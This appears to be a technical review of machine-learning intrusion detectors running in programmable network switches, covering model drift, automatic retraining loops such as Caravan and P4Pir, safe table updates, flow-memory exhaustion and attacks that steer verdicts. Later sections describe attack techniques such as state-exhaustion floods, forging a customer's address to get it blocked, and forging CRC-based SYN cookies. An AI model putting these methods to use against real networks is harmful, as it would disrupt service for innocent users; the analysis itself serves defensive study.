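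Reports differ on the size of the rise. Cloudflare gives 580%, while SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) gives 882%. The difference may arise partly because Cloudflare compares shares of all attacks rather than counts. For instance, its reported 122% increase in other UDP floods matches the rise in their share from 14.06% to 31.31%. The total number of attacks grew by about 31% between the first two quarters, so a 580% rise in share would mean a 791% rise in number, which is still below 882%. Cloudflare's 580% is the safer figure, but by either one, attacks of this type multiplied within three months.

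Working backwards from 0.05% gives CLDAP floods a share of about 10% of attacks in the second quarter and 1.5% in the first. A model trained in the first quarter would have had few examples of them to learn from, and training tends to use a small tree's few branches for more common attacks. The example tree in the second section would have missed these floods completely, because it labels every packet from ports 124 to 1023 as benign and CLDAP replies come from port 389.

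Suppose such a model detects 95% of all other attacks and no CLDAP floods. Its recall, counted by attack, would be 93.6% in the first quarter, 85.5% in the second and 95.0% in the third. An operator who looked only at the third quarter might believe the model had recovered, when recall had risen only because attackers had switched to methods it could detect.

A model trained in the second quarter has the opposite problem. It would have had many CLDAP examples and might have learned to label every long packet from port 389 as an attack. Suppose this rule blocked 10,000 flows in the second quarter, 100 of them benign, for a precision of 99%. The number of CLDAP attacks then fell by about 99.3%. If attack flows fell equally, the rule would block about 68 attack flows and the same 100 benign ones in the third quarter, and its precision would be 41%. It would do no more harm to benign traffic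 than before, but it would stop very few attacks. The model would also have had few examples of DNS amplification, which made up only about 1.1% of attacks in the second quarter and then tripled.

Frequent retraining on recent traffic would fix both models but create another weakness. A model trained only on the third quarter would probably lose its rule for CLDAP, and attackers could return to CLDAP as quickly as they left it. The operator can keep older examples in the training set or leave a fixed rule for port 389 in the switch, which takes only a few table entries. SiliconANGLE also reports that SSDP and SNMP floods fell by 87% and 89% respectively while CLDAP was rising, so the same applies to other protocols that attackers now use less.

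### How much accuracy a fixed model loses

Researchers usually measure drift by training a model on one attack and testing it on another. Zang, Zheng and colleagues did this in *Towards Continuous Threat Defense* for P4Pir, a detector in the gateway that connects IoT devices to the internet. P4Pir converts trees and forests into feature tables and a final table, much as IIsy does. They ran the tests in software, on a Raspberry Pi and a Dell gateway, so the results are evidence about the models but not about a switch chip. The table gives F1 scores for the new attack before and after P4Pir retrained the model.

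| Original attack, then new attack | Tree, fixed | Tree, retrained | Forest, fixed | Forest, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Port scan, then denial of service | 0.568 | 0.868 | 0.027 | 0.869 |
| Port scan, then botnet | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| SYN flood, then vulnerability scan | 0.270 | 0.972 | 0.788 | 0.999 |
| SYN flood, then UDP flood | 0.606 | 0.949 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| SYN flood, then HTTP flood | 0.924 | 0.970 | 0.876 | 0.943 |

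The first two rows use CICIDS2017 and the others use Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of IoT traffic. How much a fixed model's performance drops depends heavily on which attack comes next. A forest trained on port scans recognised the botnet almost perfectly but missed nearly all of the denial-of-service traffic. Its accuracy in the denial-of-service case was still 73.1%, because it labelled most of the benign traffic correctly.

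The gains from retraining are less certain than they look. All the models in the table used source and destination addresses as features, so a retrained model may have learned only the new attacker's address. On Edge-IIoTset, the retrained tree's accuracy was 94.5%, 90.3% and 94.1% for the three new attacks. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply that correctly labelled benign packets made up at most about 2% of each test. Either the tests contained hardly any benign traffic or the tree labelled most of it as attack. In both cases, the high F1 scores don't show that the retrained tree can recognise benign traffic.

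A model can sometimes detect an attack that is new to it, as Sahin and colleagues' forest did on the last day of the AmLight recordings. But the forest was trained on days from the same week, so the test shows little about how it would handle slower changes in traffic.

Michel and colleagues studied slower ageing with UGR16, a set of flow records from an internet provider. They argue that retraining always comes too late, because attackers choose when to change, and that engineers should choose stable features instead. Their stability score for a feature combines how far its statistics move from one interval to the next with how far they have moved since the start. The second distance is necessary because a feature that shifts by 1% a week never makes a large jump but is far from its starting point after a year.

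At the last test interval, models using the features chosen this way scored 0.60 on retained expectancy, Michel and colleagues' measure of lasting performance, compared with 0.38 for models using ordinary flow-record features. Many of the candidate features describe which computers exchange traffic. This pattern is harder to disguise than packet sizes, because a scanner still has to contact many machines. These features are also harder for a switch to compute, because it would have to remember connections between many pairs of addresses. A count of distinct sources per destination, as in INDDoS, captures a small part of the pattern. The study did not test its own features in a switch.

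### Caravan's retraining loop

If the model has to change, the operator needs fresh labels, and people can't label traffic as fast as it arrives. *CARAVAN* (Zhang, Imran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that repeatedly labels traffic and updates the model automatically.

1. The switch sends a random sample of packets to the control plane, together with the model's verdict on each. In the hardware test, it sampled about one in 1,000 from a stream of 500,000 packets a second, so a window of 500 samples filled in about a second.
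2. A slower source labels the samples in the window. This can be a blocklist of addresses, a set of hand-written rules, a larger neural network or a language model. If there are several sources, the majority decides.
3. Caravan calculates the "accuracy proxy", which is the F1 score of the switch's verdicts with the generated labels in place of the true ones.
4. If the proxy drops sharply from one window to the next, Caravan starts retraining. It stops when further retraining brings little improvement.
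5. For retraining, it builds a dataset with the same number of examples from each class and trains the model on a GPU.
6. The control plane installs the new weights in the data plane, and the model uses them for the packets that follow.

Balancing the classes in step 5 keeps the model from ignoring rare attacks. But the model then trains on a much higher share of attacks than live traffic contains, which tends to make it label too many benign flows as attacks. After each update, an operator would have to check the false positive rate on traffic with a realistic share of attacks.

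The sources in step 2 are all too slow or too crude to act as the detector. A blocklist, for example, contains only some of the attackers. Treating every other address as benign would add wrong labels to the training set, so Caravan uses only the flows that the blocklist positively identifies and leaves the rest unlabelled. In a test of IoT device identification, a list that covered only 10% of flows still produced gains comparable to those from true labels.

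A language model can label every flow, but this is expensive. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and estimated that a later version would cost up to $144 an hour at one 1,000-token request per second. So they also asked GPT-4 to write its criteria as a short Python function, which labelled the next few windows at almost no cost. Calling GPT-4 only every fourth, seventh or tenth window used 65.4% fewer tokens on average, with nearly the same gain. The function became unreliable as soon as a new kind of traffic appeared, which was when good labels mattered most.

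### What the loop gains and what it costs

In software simulations on two attack datasets and the one with IoT devices, Caravan's F1 scores were on average 30.3% higher than those of models that stayed fixed. This probably means percentage points, because Zhang and colleagues define the gain as the increase in the F1 score. With a neural network as the labeller, the gain was within 0.4% to 2.1% of what true labels would have achieved. With GPT-4, the gap was as large as 11%.

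The trigger used an average of 61.3% less GPU time than retraining after every window. The reduction was at most about 16 seconds per run because the datasets had only 5,000 to 108,000 samples, but it matters more for an operator with many switches and models. Retraining less often can also improve the model. In the hardware test, Caravan sometimes did better than continuous retraining, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the small model.

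The loop is also fast. For a window of 100 packets, retrieving the data, labelling it and calculating the proxy together took about 9 milliseconds, retraining took 15 and installing the new weights took 46. These figures are for the neural-network labeller; a request to GPT-4 takes much longer. The detector could adapt within about a second, including the time needed to fill a window. That is fast enough to help during all but the shortest floods.

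In Caravan's hardware test, a Tofino switch sampled the packets, but the model ran on an attached FPGA that imitated the Taurus design. The update therefore replaced a neural network's weights and did not rewrite match-action tables. The F1 score was on average 30% higher than with a fixed model, and Caravan used 56% less processor time than continuous retraining.

The test used 35 million packets from CICIDS2017, split equally among seven attacks. At half a million packets a second, it would last 70 seconds, with a new attack every ten seconds. This is a demanding test of how quickly the loop reacts to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't cover months of gradual change, during which the proxy might never drop sharply enough to start retraining. An operator could guard against that by also comparing each week's proxy with its value just after the last update.

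Random sampling is another limit because it rarely captures short intrusions, so the training set contains far more packets from floods than from these intrusions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uneven traffic could make the method less effective in real networks. They leave better sampling to future work.

### When the labeller makes the same mistake

Caravan's accuracy proxy measures how closely the model agrees with the labeller. Suppose a window contains 100 attack flows, 40 of them from a new attack that both the model and the labeller misclassify as benign. If both classify all other flows correctly, they agree on every flow and the proxy is 1.0. The model's true recall is 60% and its F1 score is 0.75, but the proxy does not trigger retraining.

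Now suppose that the model detects all 100 attack flows and only the labeller misses the 40. The proxy falls to 0.75 even though the model has made no mistakes. Retraining fits the model to the labeller's labels whether or not they are correct, so if the drop triggers retraining, the model learns to let the new attack through and the proxy rises again.

Zhang and colleagues present the proxy only as a signal of relative change, not as a measure of true accuracy. In their tests, it fell and recovered with the true F1 score when new attacks appeared. But the neural network that supplied the labels had been trained on other parts of CICIDS2017 and on its 2018 successor from the same institute. That training data probably included many of the attacks that were new to the switch's model. In live traffic, a truly new attack is likely to be new to the neural network as well.

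Retraining worked even though the neural network and GPT-4 that labelled the traffic had F1 scores of only about 0.7 to 0.8 on a small set of test flows. That is plausible if the errors are scattered, because correct labels for similar flows outweigh them. Errors that always affect the same kind of traffic don't cancel out this way. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the labels' accuracy far enough, the retrained model performed worse than the original.

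Using several labellers helps only if they make different mistakes, so a blocklist and a neural network are a better combination than two neural networks trained on the same recordings. The results don't show how well the majority vote works, because each of the three datasets in the main tests had a single labeller.

Some labels can also come from outside the detector. *IXP Scrubber*, a 2022 system for internet exchanges, where many networks connect to each other, learns from blackholing, in which a network under attack asks its neighbours to discard all traffic to one of its addresses. The request is evidence of an attack, and it doesn't depend on any model's output. Blackholed traffic also includes legitimate packets, which have to be separated from the flood before training. For attacks too small for blackholing, the most reliable check is still to have an analyst investigate a small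 random sample of flows, including some that both the model and the labeller classify as benign.

### Retraining on whatever looks unusual

P4Pir retrains its detector without a labeller that knows any attacks. Its data plane sends each packet's features to the control plane in a short message called a digest. There, an algorithm called Isolation Forest looks for outliers by repeatedly splitting the data at random values. A packet that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as unusual. P4Pir labels the unusual packets as attacks, trains a new tree or forest on these labels and installs it.

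| | Caravan | P4Pir |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to the control plane | about one packet in 1,000 in the hardware test | features of every packet |
| Source of labels | blocklists, rules, a larger model | outliers |
| When it retrains | when the accuracy proxy drops | at regular intervals |
| Platform of the main test | FPGA beside a Tofino switch | software switch |

In Zang and colleagues' test of P4Pir with an HTTP flood, updating every five minutes raised accuracy to about 99%, and updating every ten minutes made little difference. Shorter intervals gave worse results because there was less traffic to learn from. P4Pir therefore reacts much more slowly than Caravan, and many floods would be over before its first update. Sending a digest for every packet is feasible on a gateway that forwards less than 100 Mbps. On a switch with 100 Gbps ports, it would overwhelm the control plane, so P4Pir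 would have to sample as well.

The larger difficulty is that unusualness is an unreliable sign of harm. The first packets of a new protocol are outliers, so P4Pir could learn to drop traffic from a video service that had just moved to QUIC. During a heavy flood, most packets belong to the attack and resemble each other, so the benign packets may look more unusual. On UDP floods, Isolation Forest reached an AUC of 80%, meaning it ranked a random attack packet as more unusual than a random benign one in 80% of cases. Zang and colleagues chose it because the two alternatives they tried raised even more false alarms.

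Automatic blocking can also distort the data for the next round of training. When the switch drops a legitimate client's packets, the client keeps trying to connect, and these repeated attempts may look like a scan. The next model could then learn from the effects of the previous model's mistake. Attackers can also exploit automatic retraining by sending traffic designed to mislead the model (see the section on hostile input).

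### How an update reaches the switch

When a detector is built from match-action tables, the control plane converts the retrained model into new table entries and writes them to the switch through an interface such as P4Runtime. The switch keeps forwarding packets during the update. New entries can move a threshold, change a label or add a branch if the new model fits the existing tables.

The compiled program fixes everything else: which header fields the parser extracts, which stateful features the registers hold, and the number and maximum size of the tables. If the new model needs another feature, engineers have to change, recompile and reload the program. Reloading interrupts forwarding and normally clears the registers, so the detector loses its record of the flows it was tracking. Zang and colleagues note that a sharp fall in accuracy may mean that the old features no longer describe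 the traffic. In that case, new table entries can't repair the model.

Some designs need a reload for every update. Zang and colleagues mention an earlier system that writes the tree directly into the program as if-else statements, which saves tables but makes the thresholds part of the code. An operator who expects to retrain often should keep the thresholds in tables and leave spare entries in each, because the next tree may have more ranges than the current one.

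### A half-finished update

A table-based model usually spans several tables, and the control plane cannot change them all at once. The switch processes packets that arrive between two writes using part of the old model and part of the new one. The made-up detector below uses only packet length, so it has only a length table and a final table.

| Model | Length table | Final table |
|---|---|---|
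| Old | 0–500 bytes: 00; longer: 01 | 00: benign; 01: attack |
| New | 0–200 bytes: 00; 201–1,200 bytes: 01; longer: 10 | 00: attack; 01: benign; 10: attack |

The new model was trained on a flood of very small packets, so it labels them as attacks and raises the limit for large ones. Both the old and new models label a 400-byte packet as benign, but the tables don't if only one table has been updated.

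| Tables in the switch | Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both old | 00 | benign |
| Both new | 01 | benign |
| New length table, old final table | 01 | attack |
| Old length table, new final table | 00 | attack |

Changing the order of the writes doesn't help, because both mixtures give the wrong verdict. If the second write comes a millisecond after the first, up to about 149,000 packets can pass through a full 100 Gbps port in between. A large model needs hundreds or thousands of writes, so the gap may be much longer. A detector like Flowrest stores its verdict on a flow and applies it to later packets, so a single verdict from a mixture could block a connection until it ends.

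P4Pir avoids this with a second copy of the tables, which Zang and colleagues call shadow tables. The control plane writes the complete new model into the inactive copy while packets continue to use the active one. It then switches copies by changing a single flag entry, so packets never use a mix of the old and new models.

Version tags achieve the same result within one set of tables. An early stage reads the current version number and attaches it to the packet's internal data. Every later table matches on this number as well as its usual fields. The final table would contain these five entries during the update.

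| Version | Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | benign |
| 1 | 01 | attack |
| 2 | 00 | attack |
| 2 | 01 | benign |
| 2 | 10 | attack |

The length table also has entries for both versions. A 400-byte packet gets code 00 under version 1 and code 01 under version 2, and the verdict is "benign" in both cases. Once all the new entries are in place, the control plane changes the current version from 1 to 2. Packets already in the pipeline keep version 1 until they leave. This works only if the switch reads the version once per packet. If each stage read it again, a packet could still be processed by both models.

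Zang and colleagues compared shadow tables with deleting all the entries and writing new ones. Deleting the entries increased packet loss for about five seconds. The shadow update had no noticeable effect on loss or throughput, and the new model took effect about two seconds sooner. These times come from a software switch and would differ on a chip, but the order of events would be the same.

Both methods need room for two models. Akem and Fiore's tree used 8% of a Tofino switch's ternary memory, so two versions of a similar size would fit in about 16%. A forest that fills most of the available memory can't be updated this way. Keeping the old model also lets the control plane return to it by changing the flag back, but the operator still needs rules for when to do so.

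Detectors that follow a flow over several packets need more than a tag on each packet. SpliDT stores the number of the small tree that a flow has reached, and tree number four may test different features in the new model than in the old one. Brain-on-Switch stores codes for the last seven packets, and a new model may assign these codes differently. The switch would then apply the new model to values that the old one had produced. To prevent this, the switch can store the model version with each flow, which takes at least one bit per slot, and let existing flows finish with the old model. Long connections could keep the old model in memory for hours, so the operator needs to set a time limit after which the switch clears their registers and starts again.

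If there isn't enough room for two models, or if the program itself has to change, the operator can divert traffic to another switch during the update. The operator has to move the traffic before the first write and return it only after the last one. The other switch needs enough spare capacity and a working detector, and it has no record of earlier packets from flows already in progress. Letting the traffic bypass the detector is simpler, but leaves the network without this protection until the update finishes.

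## What fails when the switch runs out of memory for flows?

A detector that uses stateful features needs a memory slot for every flow it follows. When the slots run out, the switch still forwards packets at line rate and the detector still produces verdicts, but it may compute them from the wrong data or with a weaker model. An operator can't tell from the verdicts alone that this has happened.

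### Two flows in one slot

The switch finds a flow's slot by hashing the five values that identify the flow. In Flowrest, a hash of up to 16 bits selects one of up to 65,536 slots. The hash spreads flows roughly at random, so two flows can land in the same slot while thousands of other slots are empty.

If the switch doesn't check which flow a slot belongs to, it mixes the features of flows that share the slot. Suppose a video stream has sent ten packets of 1,400 bytes and a remote login session has sent ten of 100 bytes. Their shared slot describes a flow of 20 packets with a mean length of 750 bytes, although neither flow sent a packet of that size. The shortest recorded gap may be between a video packet and a login packet. The model wasn't trained on such mixtures, but its tables still return a label.

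To prevent this, Flowrest stores a second, 32-bit hash next to the features and compares it with the hash of each arriving packet. Two random flows in the same slot share this second hash only about once in 4.3 billion cases. Brain-on-Switch has a similar check, which uses a hash because the five values that identify a flow are together too long for the switch to read and write in one operation. The check takes a few bytes per slot and keeps the two flows' features from mixing, but the switch still has nowhere to store the second flow's features.

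### How many flows fit

A given flow lands in a particular one of m slots with probability 1/m. The chance that at least one of n other flows shares a new flow's slot is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/m)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−n/m).

The table applies this to 65,536 slots. The last column gives the share of flows left without a slot if each slot stays with the first flow to claim it.

| Active flows | Flows that share a slot | Flows without a slot |
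|---:|---:|---:|
| 6,554 | 10% | 5% |
| 32,768 | 39% | 21% |
| 65,536 | 63% | 37% |
| 131,072 | 86% | 57% |

A switch with room for a million flows, as in the SpliDT comparison, can't reliably track that many if it assigns slots by hashing. To keep fewer than 5% of flows in shared slots, the operator can plan for only about 51,000 active flows per million slots.

A flow also counts as active after its last packet, until the switch releases its slot. This matters because many internet flows end almost immediately. *immUNITY* (Wei, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 15-minute recording from a Japanese backbone network on a December afternoon in 2024. The recording contained 13.7 million TCP flows, or about 15,000 new ones a second. Scans, typically of one or two packets each, made up 71% of the flows, and benign connections made up 4%. On a link like this, a detector that reserves a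 slot for every new flow would use most of its memory on scans, even on a quiet day.

Yan and colleagues took 2,000 new flows a second as a normal load, based on a 2015 measurement of a Meta web server and the growth of internet traffic since then. That may be realistic for a switch in front of a server, but the Japanese link had more than seven times as many new flows a second.

### A flood fills the table in a fraction of a second

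If an attacker forges a new source address for every packet, each packet starts a new flow. At a million packets a second, such a flood fills 63% of a table with 65,536 slots in about 0.07 seconds and 99% in about 0.3 seconds. With the smallest Ethernet packets, the flood uses 672 Mbps, less than 1% of a 100 Gbps port. With sixteen times as many slots, reaching 99% would take 4.8 seconds.

Singh and colleagues call this a state exhaustion attack and list it as a general risk of flow-level detection. The flood degrades the detector just when the operator needs it. It can also hide an intrusion, because the switch will probably have no free slot to track one that starts half a second into the flood.

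Traffic can also occupy many slots without forged addresses. A scan of all 65,535 TCP ports on one computer creates 65,535 flows, enough to occupy 63% of the slots if none expires during the scan. An amplification attack may create far fewer flows. If 5,000 reflectors each reply from one port to the same port at the victim, they create 5,000 flows and occupy about 7% of the slots, however many packets they send. If the attacker varies the source port in the forged requests, the replies go to different ports at the victim, which multiplies the number of flows.

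### Timeouts and eviction

The control plane clears a flow's slot once Flowrest has classified the flow, which takes at least two packets. The slot of a single-packet flow therefore becomes available only after a timeout, which starts at the flow's last packet.

During a flood of single-packet flows, each packet blocks a slot for the length of the timeout, T. The slot then stays free until another packet happens to hit it, on average m/r seconds later, where r is the number of packets per second. The share of slots blocked at any moment is therefore

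T / (T + m/r).

With 65,536 slots and a million packets a second, a ten-second timeout leaves 99% of the slots blocked, a one-second timeout leaves 94%, and a 32-millisecond timeout leaves 33%. With the shortest timeout, however, a benign flow that pauses for longer than 32 milliseconds can lose its slot, and the switch then has to restart its count for that flow.

Akem and colleagues simulated timeouts from 32 milliseconds to 32 seconds on ToN-IoT and found that the choice made little difference, with about 2% of flows classified late at every setting. But their version of the dataset has only 240,800 flows, fewer than the example flood creates in a quarter of a second, so the simulation can't show how much a short timeout helps in such a flood.

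The switch could also evict the old flow whenever a new one arrives. In the example flood, a new flow would then overwrite each slot every 66 milliseconds on average. A benign flow with 10 milliseconds between packets would have a 74% chance of reaching its third packet before losing its slot, but only a 34% chance of reaching its eighth. Slow attacks such as SlowLoris would almost never stay in memory long enough for the detector to recognise them. If old flows keep their slots instead, the switch continues to track connections that existed before the flood but misses most new ones. Neither policy is good enough on its own for intrusion detection.

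### Falling back to a simpler model

When a flow has no slot, Flowrest fails open, forwarding the flow's packets without classifying them. Brain-on-Switch and NetBeacon instead fall back to models that classify each packet separately. NetBeacon also lets a new flow take over a slot once the old flow has ended or been classified with high confidence.

The fallback can be much weaker than the main model. In Brain-on-Switch it scored between 0.327 and 0.759 on the four tasks, with the lowest score on the botnet task, where the complete system reached 0.974. At 2,000 new flows a second, only 1.4% to 5.2% of flows used the fallback, so it hardly affected the overall result. In a flood that blocks 94% of the slots, the fallback would handle most new flows.

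Wei and colleagues simulated NetBeacon on backbone traffic and reported that its flow table can overflow even at modest traffic rates. On a 2019 recording from New York, NetBeacon labelled at least one packet from 49.5% of benign addresses as an attack. NetBeacon falls back on a single-packet model when the table is full, but it also uses that model in other cases, so not all of these errors come from full memory. Requiring several suspicious flows before flagging an address reduced the share to 2.3%, which suggests that a fallback classification of a single packet should not be enough to block a source.

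Yan and colleagues also tried sending some of the flows without slots to a larger model on a server, which gave better results than the fallback when there were very many flows. However, during a flood, attack packets would also go to the server and could overload it.

They also suggest that the switch could put each flow's first seven packets in a low-priority queue, which needs no extra flow memory, because Brain-on-Switch can't give a verdict before the eighth. On a full link, established traffic would then take priority over a flood of very short flows, but also over every new connection. A DNS lookup would stay in the low-priority queue throughout because it lasts only a packet or two.

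### Remembering the benign flows

immUNITY, a system by Wei and colleagues, combines a Tofino switch with a SmartNIC that has room for 110 million flows. It uses the switch's memory mainly for flows that it no longer needs to examine.

1. The switch looks up the packet's source in a table of known attackers. If it finds a match, it diverts the packet to a scrubbing system.
2. It then checks whether the flow is in a filter of benign flows. If so, the packet goes straight to its destination.
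3. For every other packet, the switch sends a 14-byte summary to the SmartNIC, with three summaries in each frame.
4. From a flow's third packet, a decision tree on the SmartNIC can classify it as benign. The SmartNIC then adds the flow to the filter through the data plane, which takes about 5 microseconds.

The filter stores a 16-bit fingerprint of each flow instead of its features. Each position has two levels. A new fingerprint goes into the first level and moves the previous one down to the second, overwriting the fingerprint stored there. The eight registers hold about two million fingerprints in 4 megabytes.

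An unknown flow passes unchecked if its fingerprint happens to match either of the two stored ones, which has a probability of 2/2^16, or about 1 in 33,000. About 300 of the 9.8 million scan flows in the Japanese recording would be missed this way. That is acceptable for scans, since a scanner's many other flows reveal it, but one exploit in 33,000 would also be missed.

Running out of memory is less harmful here than in the other designs. If the filter loses a benign flow, the switch sends the next packet's summary to the SmartNIC, which examines the flow again. This adds work but doesn't cause a wrong verdict, as long as the SmartNIC can keep up. In a simulation with seven million benign flows active at once, the filter recognised only 61% of benign packets. Wei and colleagues' formula puts the SmartNIC's resulting load at about 35 million packets a second. They estimate its capacity at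 53 million, but they measured only one core, at 3.3 million, and assumed that 16 cores would be 16 times as fast. In another simulation, halving the filter raised the SmartNIC's share of packets from 10.9% to 35.5%, so a smaller filter could quickly use up the spare capacity.

A flood with forged sources can't push benign flows out of the filter, because its single-packet flows never reach the third packet. The load falls on the SmartNIC instead. It could easily handle a million packets a second, but a 100 Gbps port full of the smallest packets delivers almost three times the card's estimated capacity. The table of attackers doesn't help when each source appears only once. For distributed SYN floods, which send many connection requests from different sources, immUNITY can list the victim's address instead, but this also diverts the victim's legitimate traffic to the scrubbing system.

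### One flow over several paths

Even with plenty of free slots, a switch may see only part of a flow. Networks with several equal paths usually choose a path by hashing the flow, which keeps its packets together. Some choose a path for each packet instead, and a route change can move any flow partway through. If packets alternate between two switches, each switch counts half of them and measures gaps between them that are twice as long. Brain-on-Switch would then first classify the flow at about its sixteenth packet.

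Features that need both directions of a connection are even more fragile. Wei and colleagues cite a measurement near the core of the internet in which only 4–5% of flows took the same route in both directions. They designed immUNITY for the edge of a data centre, where all the traffic passes through it, and they excluded one-way flows when analysing the recordings. Their results therefore don't apply to a switch in the middle of a provider's network.

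Flows can mix even within one switch, because a Tofino chip has several pipelines and packets that enter through different ones may leave through the same one. Brain-on-Switch checks a flow's identity only on the way in, but keeps the running scores for each class in the outgoing half of the pipeline. Two flows that enter through different pipelines could therefore pass their separate checks and then add to the same scores. Yan and colleagues describe this case and say it would need a second check. It did not occur in their tests, which used a single pipeline.

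### Counters and clocks that overflow

Each stored value has a fixed number of bits. A 16-bit byte total, for instance, can hold at most 65,535. After 44 packets of 1,500 bytes, the true total is 66,000, but the counter has wrapped around to 464. The computed mean packet length then falls from 1,500 bytes to about 11. If the counter instead stops at its maximum, the error is smaller at first but grows with every packet.

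Brain-on-Switch resets its scores every 128 packets to prevent overflow. Each new result adds between 0 and 15 points to every class's total, so the totals stay below 2,048 and fit into 11 bits. Without the reset, the total for a class that received 15 points each time would overflow at the 137th result and drop from 2,040 to 7, changing the flow's verdict even though its traffic had stayed the same.

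Clocks overflow in the same way. A 32-bit clock that counts nanoseconds returns to zero every 4.3 seconds. A flow that has been idle for 4.4 seconds appears to have been idle for only 0.1 seconds, so a one-second timeout doesn't release its slot. Counting in microseconds extends the period to 72 minutes. Flowrest stores 32-bit timestamps, so the longer timeouts in Akem and colleagues' simulation would need a coarser unit than nanoseconds.

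### Overload on the side paths

Some detectors also depend on recirculation, whose capacity is separate from that of the ports. Flowrest uses little of it because it recirculates a packet only when a flow takes over an expired slot, which can happen at most once per slot in each timeout period. Even with a 32-millisecond timeout and full-size packets, this uses at most about 25 Gbps of the 100 Gbps available on the chip.

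*Quark* (2025) describes a neural network that needs 102 recirculations to classify a flow on Tofino. A 100 Gbps recirculation path could carry about 1.5 million such classifications a second with the smallest packets, but only about 80,000 with 1,500-byte packets. The reported latency was 42.66 microseconds with both 1,000 and 10,000 "concurrent" classifications. The 10,000 can't all have been in progress at once, because they need 1.02 million passes, which would take about 200 microseconds even with four Tofino pipelines each processing 1.2 billion packets a second. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when the recirculation path is full.

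The path to the control plane has much less capacity. Flowrest sends a digest for each flow it classifies, and each digest requires a new forwarding rule. Wei and colleagues measured 15,385 table updates a second on a Tofino 1 switch. At that rate, installing the rules for 65,536 flows would take more than four seconds, and an attacker who sends a few packets per flow can cause that many classifications much faster.

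While a digest waits, Flowrest applies the class stored in the flow's slot, so the verdict still takes effect. If the timeout expires first and another flow takes the slot, the old flow loses its verdict, and the control plane could erase the new flow's features when it processes the delayed digest. If the switch drops the digest, the control plane never installs the forwarding rule. Flowrest's digests also carry statistics on hash collisions, so the operator may then also miss the warning that memory is full.

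### The load in published tests

None of these hardware tests reproduces a flood designed to fill the flow table.

| Detector | Load on real hardware | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flowrest | replayed datasets with 40 Gbps of background traffic | a flood of new flows |
| Brain-on-Switch | up to 450,000 new flows a second | a flood of single-packet flows |
| Quark | 10,000 classifications | a full recirculation path |
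| immUNITY | 96 Gbps, with one scan packet for every ten benign ones | a new forged source for every packet |

Akem and colleagues report almost no collisions in Flowrest's tests, which is consistent with the small number of flows in their datasets. The background traffic tests the flow table only if its packets also occupy slots.

Yan and colleagues tested Brain-on-Switch at 450,000 new flows a second by replaying ordinary flows with shorter gaps between packets. The rate resembles an attack load, but the shorter gaps also made each flow finish sooner. The published memory use suggests about 65,000 slots, and at this rate that many new flows arrive every 0.15 seconds. The scores could stay nearly unchanged only if most flows released their slots within a small fraction of a second. In a real flood, a single-packet flow would hold its slot for the full timeout.

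immUNITY's test comes closest to an attack, with about a million scan packets a second on a Tofino switch and one SmartNIC core. There was no packet loss. Most of the scan packets matched the table of known attackers, though, and that table can't recognise a source it has never seen.

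## Can an attacker steer the detector's verdicts?

An attacker can forge packets to fill the switch's flow memory or to produce a particular verdict. Wang, Mittal and Rexford (2021), in *Data-Plane Security Applications in Adversarial Settings*, distinguish two aims. In evasion, the attacker gets attack traffic past the detector, which lowers recall. In disruption, the attacker makes the detector block someone else's legitimate traffic, which raises the false positive rate.

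A successful evasion leaves the network about as exposed as it would be without the detector. Disruption is the greater danger when the detector blocks traffic automatically, because the switch then cuts off the victim. An attacker may need only a few packets to get a company's address blocked, compared with many gigabits per second to flood its link. Automatic blocking also skips review by an analyst, who might notice that the supposed attacker is a long-standing customer.

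An attacker can disrupt service because the sender writes the source address in each packet, and the switch has no other evidence of who sent it. Suppose a detector blocks any address that sends connection requests to 50 different ports within a second, and each block lasts ten minutes. An attacker can send those 50 requests with a customer's address as the source, and the switch will block the customer. The attacker never sees the replies but doesn't need them. Repeating this every ten minutes keeps the customer blocked and takes only 300 small packets an hour.

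A detector that blocks single flows is harder to misuse, because the attacker has to guess the customer's port number as well as forge their address. Networks can filter outgoing packets with forged source addresses, but the persistence of amplification attacks, which depend on such packets, shows that many don't.

### Six applications with exploitable designs

Wang and colleagues examined six security applications for programmable switches and found a way to attack each one under its designers' own assumptions about attackers. Five were open to evasion and three to disruption. None of the six used a trained model. The researchers derived the attacks from the designs and did not measure how often they would succeed on a real switch.

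It attributes this to several habits designers use to fit programs into a switch. One is grouping packets by too few fields, which saves memory. P4Knocking, for example, lets a client connect to a server only after the client sends packets to a secret series of ports. It tracks this series for each pair of addresses, so forged packets to the wrong ports disrupt the real client's sequence and cause the switch to block that client temporarily.

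Another habit is using weak hash functions. Two of the applications are SYN proxies, which protect servers from floods of connection requests. The proxy answers a request with a number called a cookie and accepts the client only if it returns the right one, which is meant to prove that the client receives packets at its stated address. Both proxies calculate the cookie with CRC, a checksum designed to detect transmission errors. An attacker who has received one cookie can work out the hidden value used to calculate it and then produce valid cookies for forged addresses. Wang and colleagues calculate that defeating the proxy in Jaqen, one of the two, doubles the number of packets an attacker has to send, which a determined attacker could manage.

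An attacker can mislead NetWarden, which looks for data smuggled out through packet timing, because it lacks some protocol checks. A switch can't easily verify a TCP checksum, because the checksum also covers the payload. If a sender puts a malformed packet halfway between two packets that are one second apart, NetWarden measures gaps of half a second. The receiver discards the malformed packet and still reads the one-second signal.

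NetWarden's simplified model of TCP could also harm ordinary users. An optional feature replaces clients' acknowledgements with its own and drops the originals, along with any data they contain. In 30 minutes of campus traffic, 17.9% of the acknowledgements in web flows contained data, so the feature could have disrupted 18% of those flows even without an attacker.

The last habit is leaving slow paths exposed. A switch uses a slow path to hand difficult packets to the control plane or a server, and attackers can overload it by sending many such packets. Wang and colleagues call the problem well known but found that few designs included even a simple rate limit.

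### The same habits in learned detectors

Flowrest and Brain-on-Switch identify flows by all five values, so they avoid the coarsest keys. But immUNITY's table of known attackers lists only source addresses, so an attacker could add an innocent address to it by forging that address in a scan. immUNITY would then divert the address's traffic to a scrubbing system rather than drop it.

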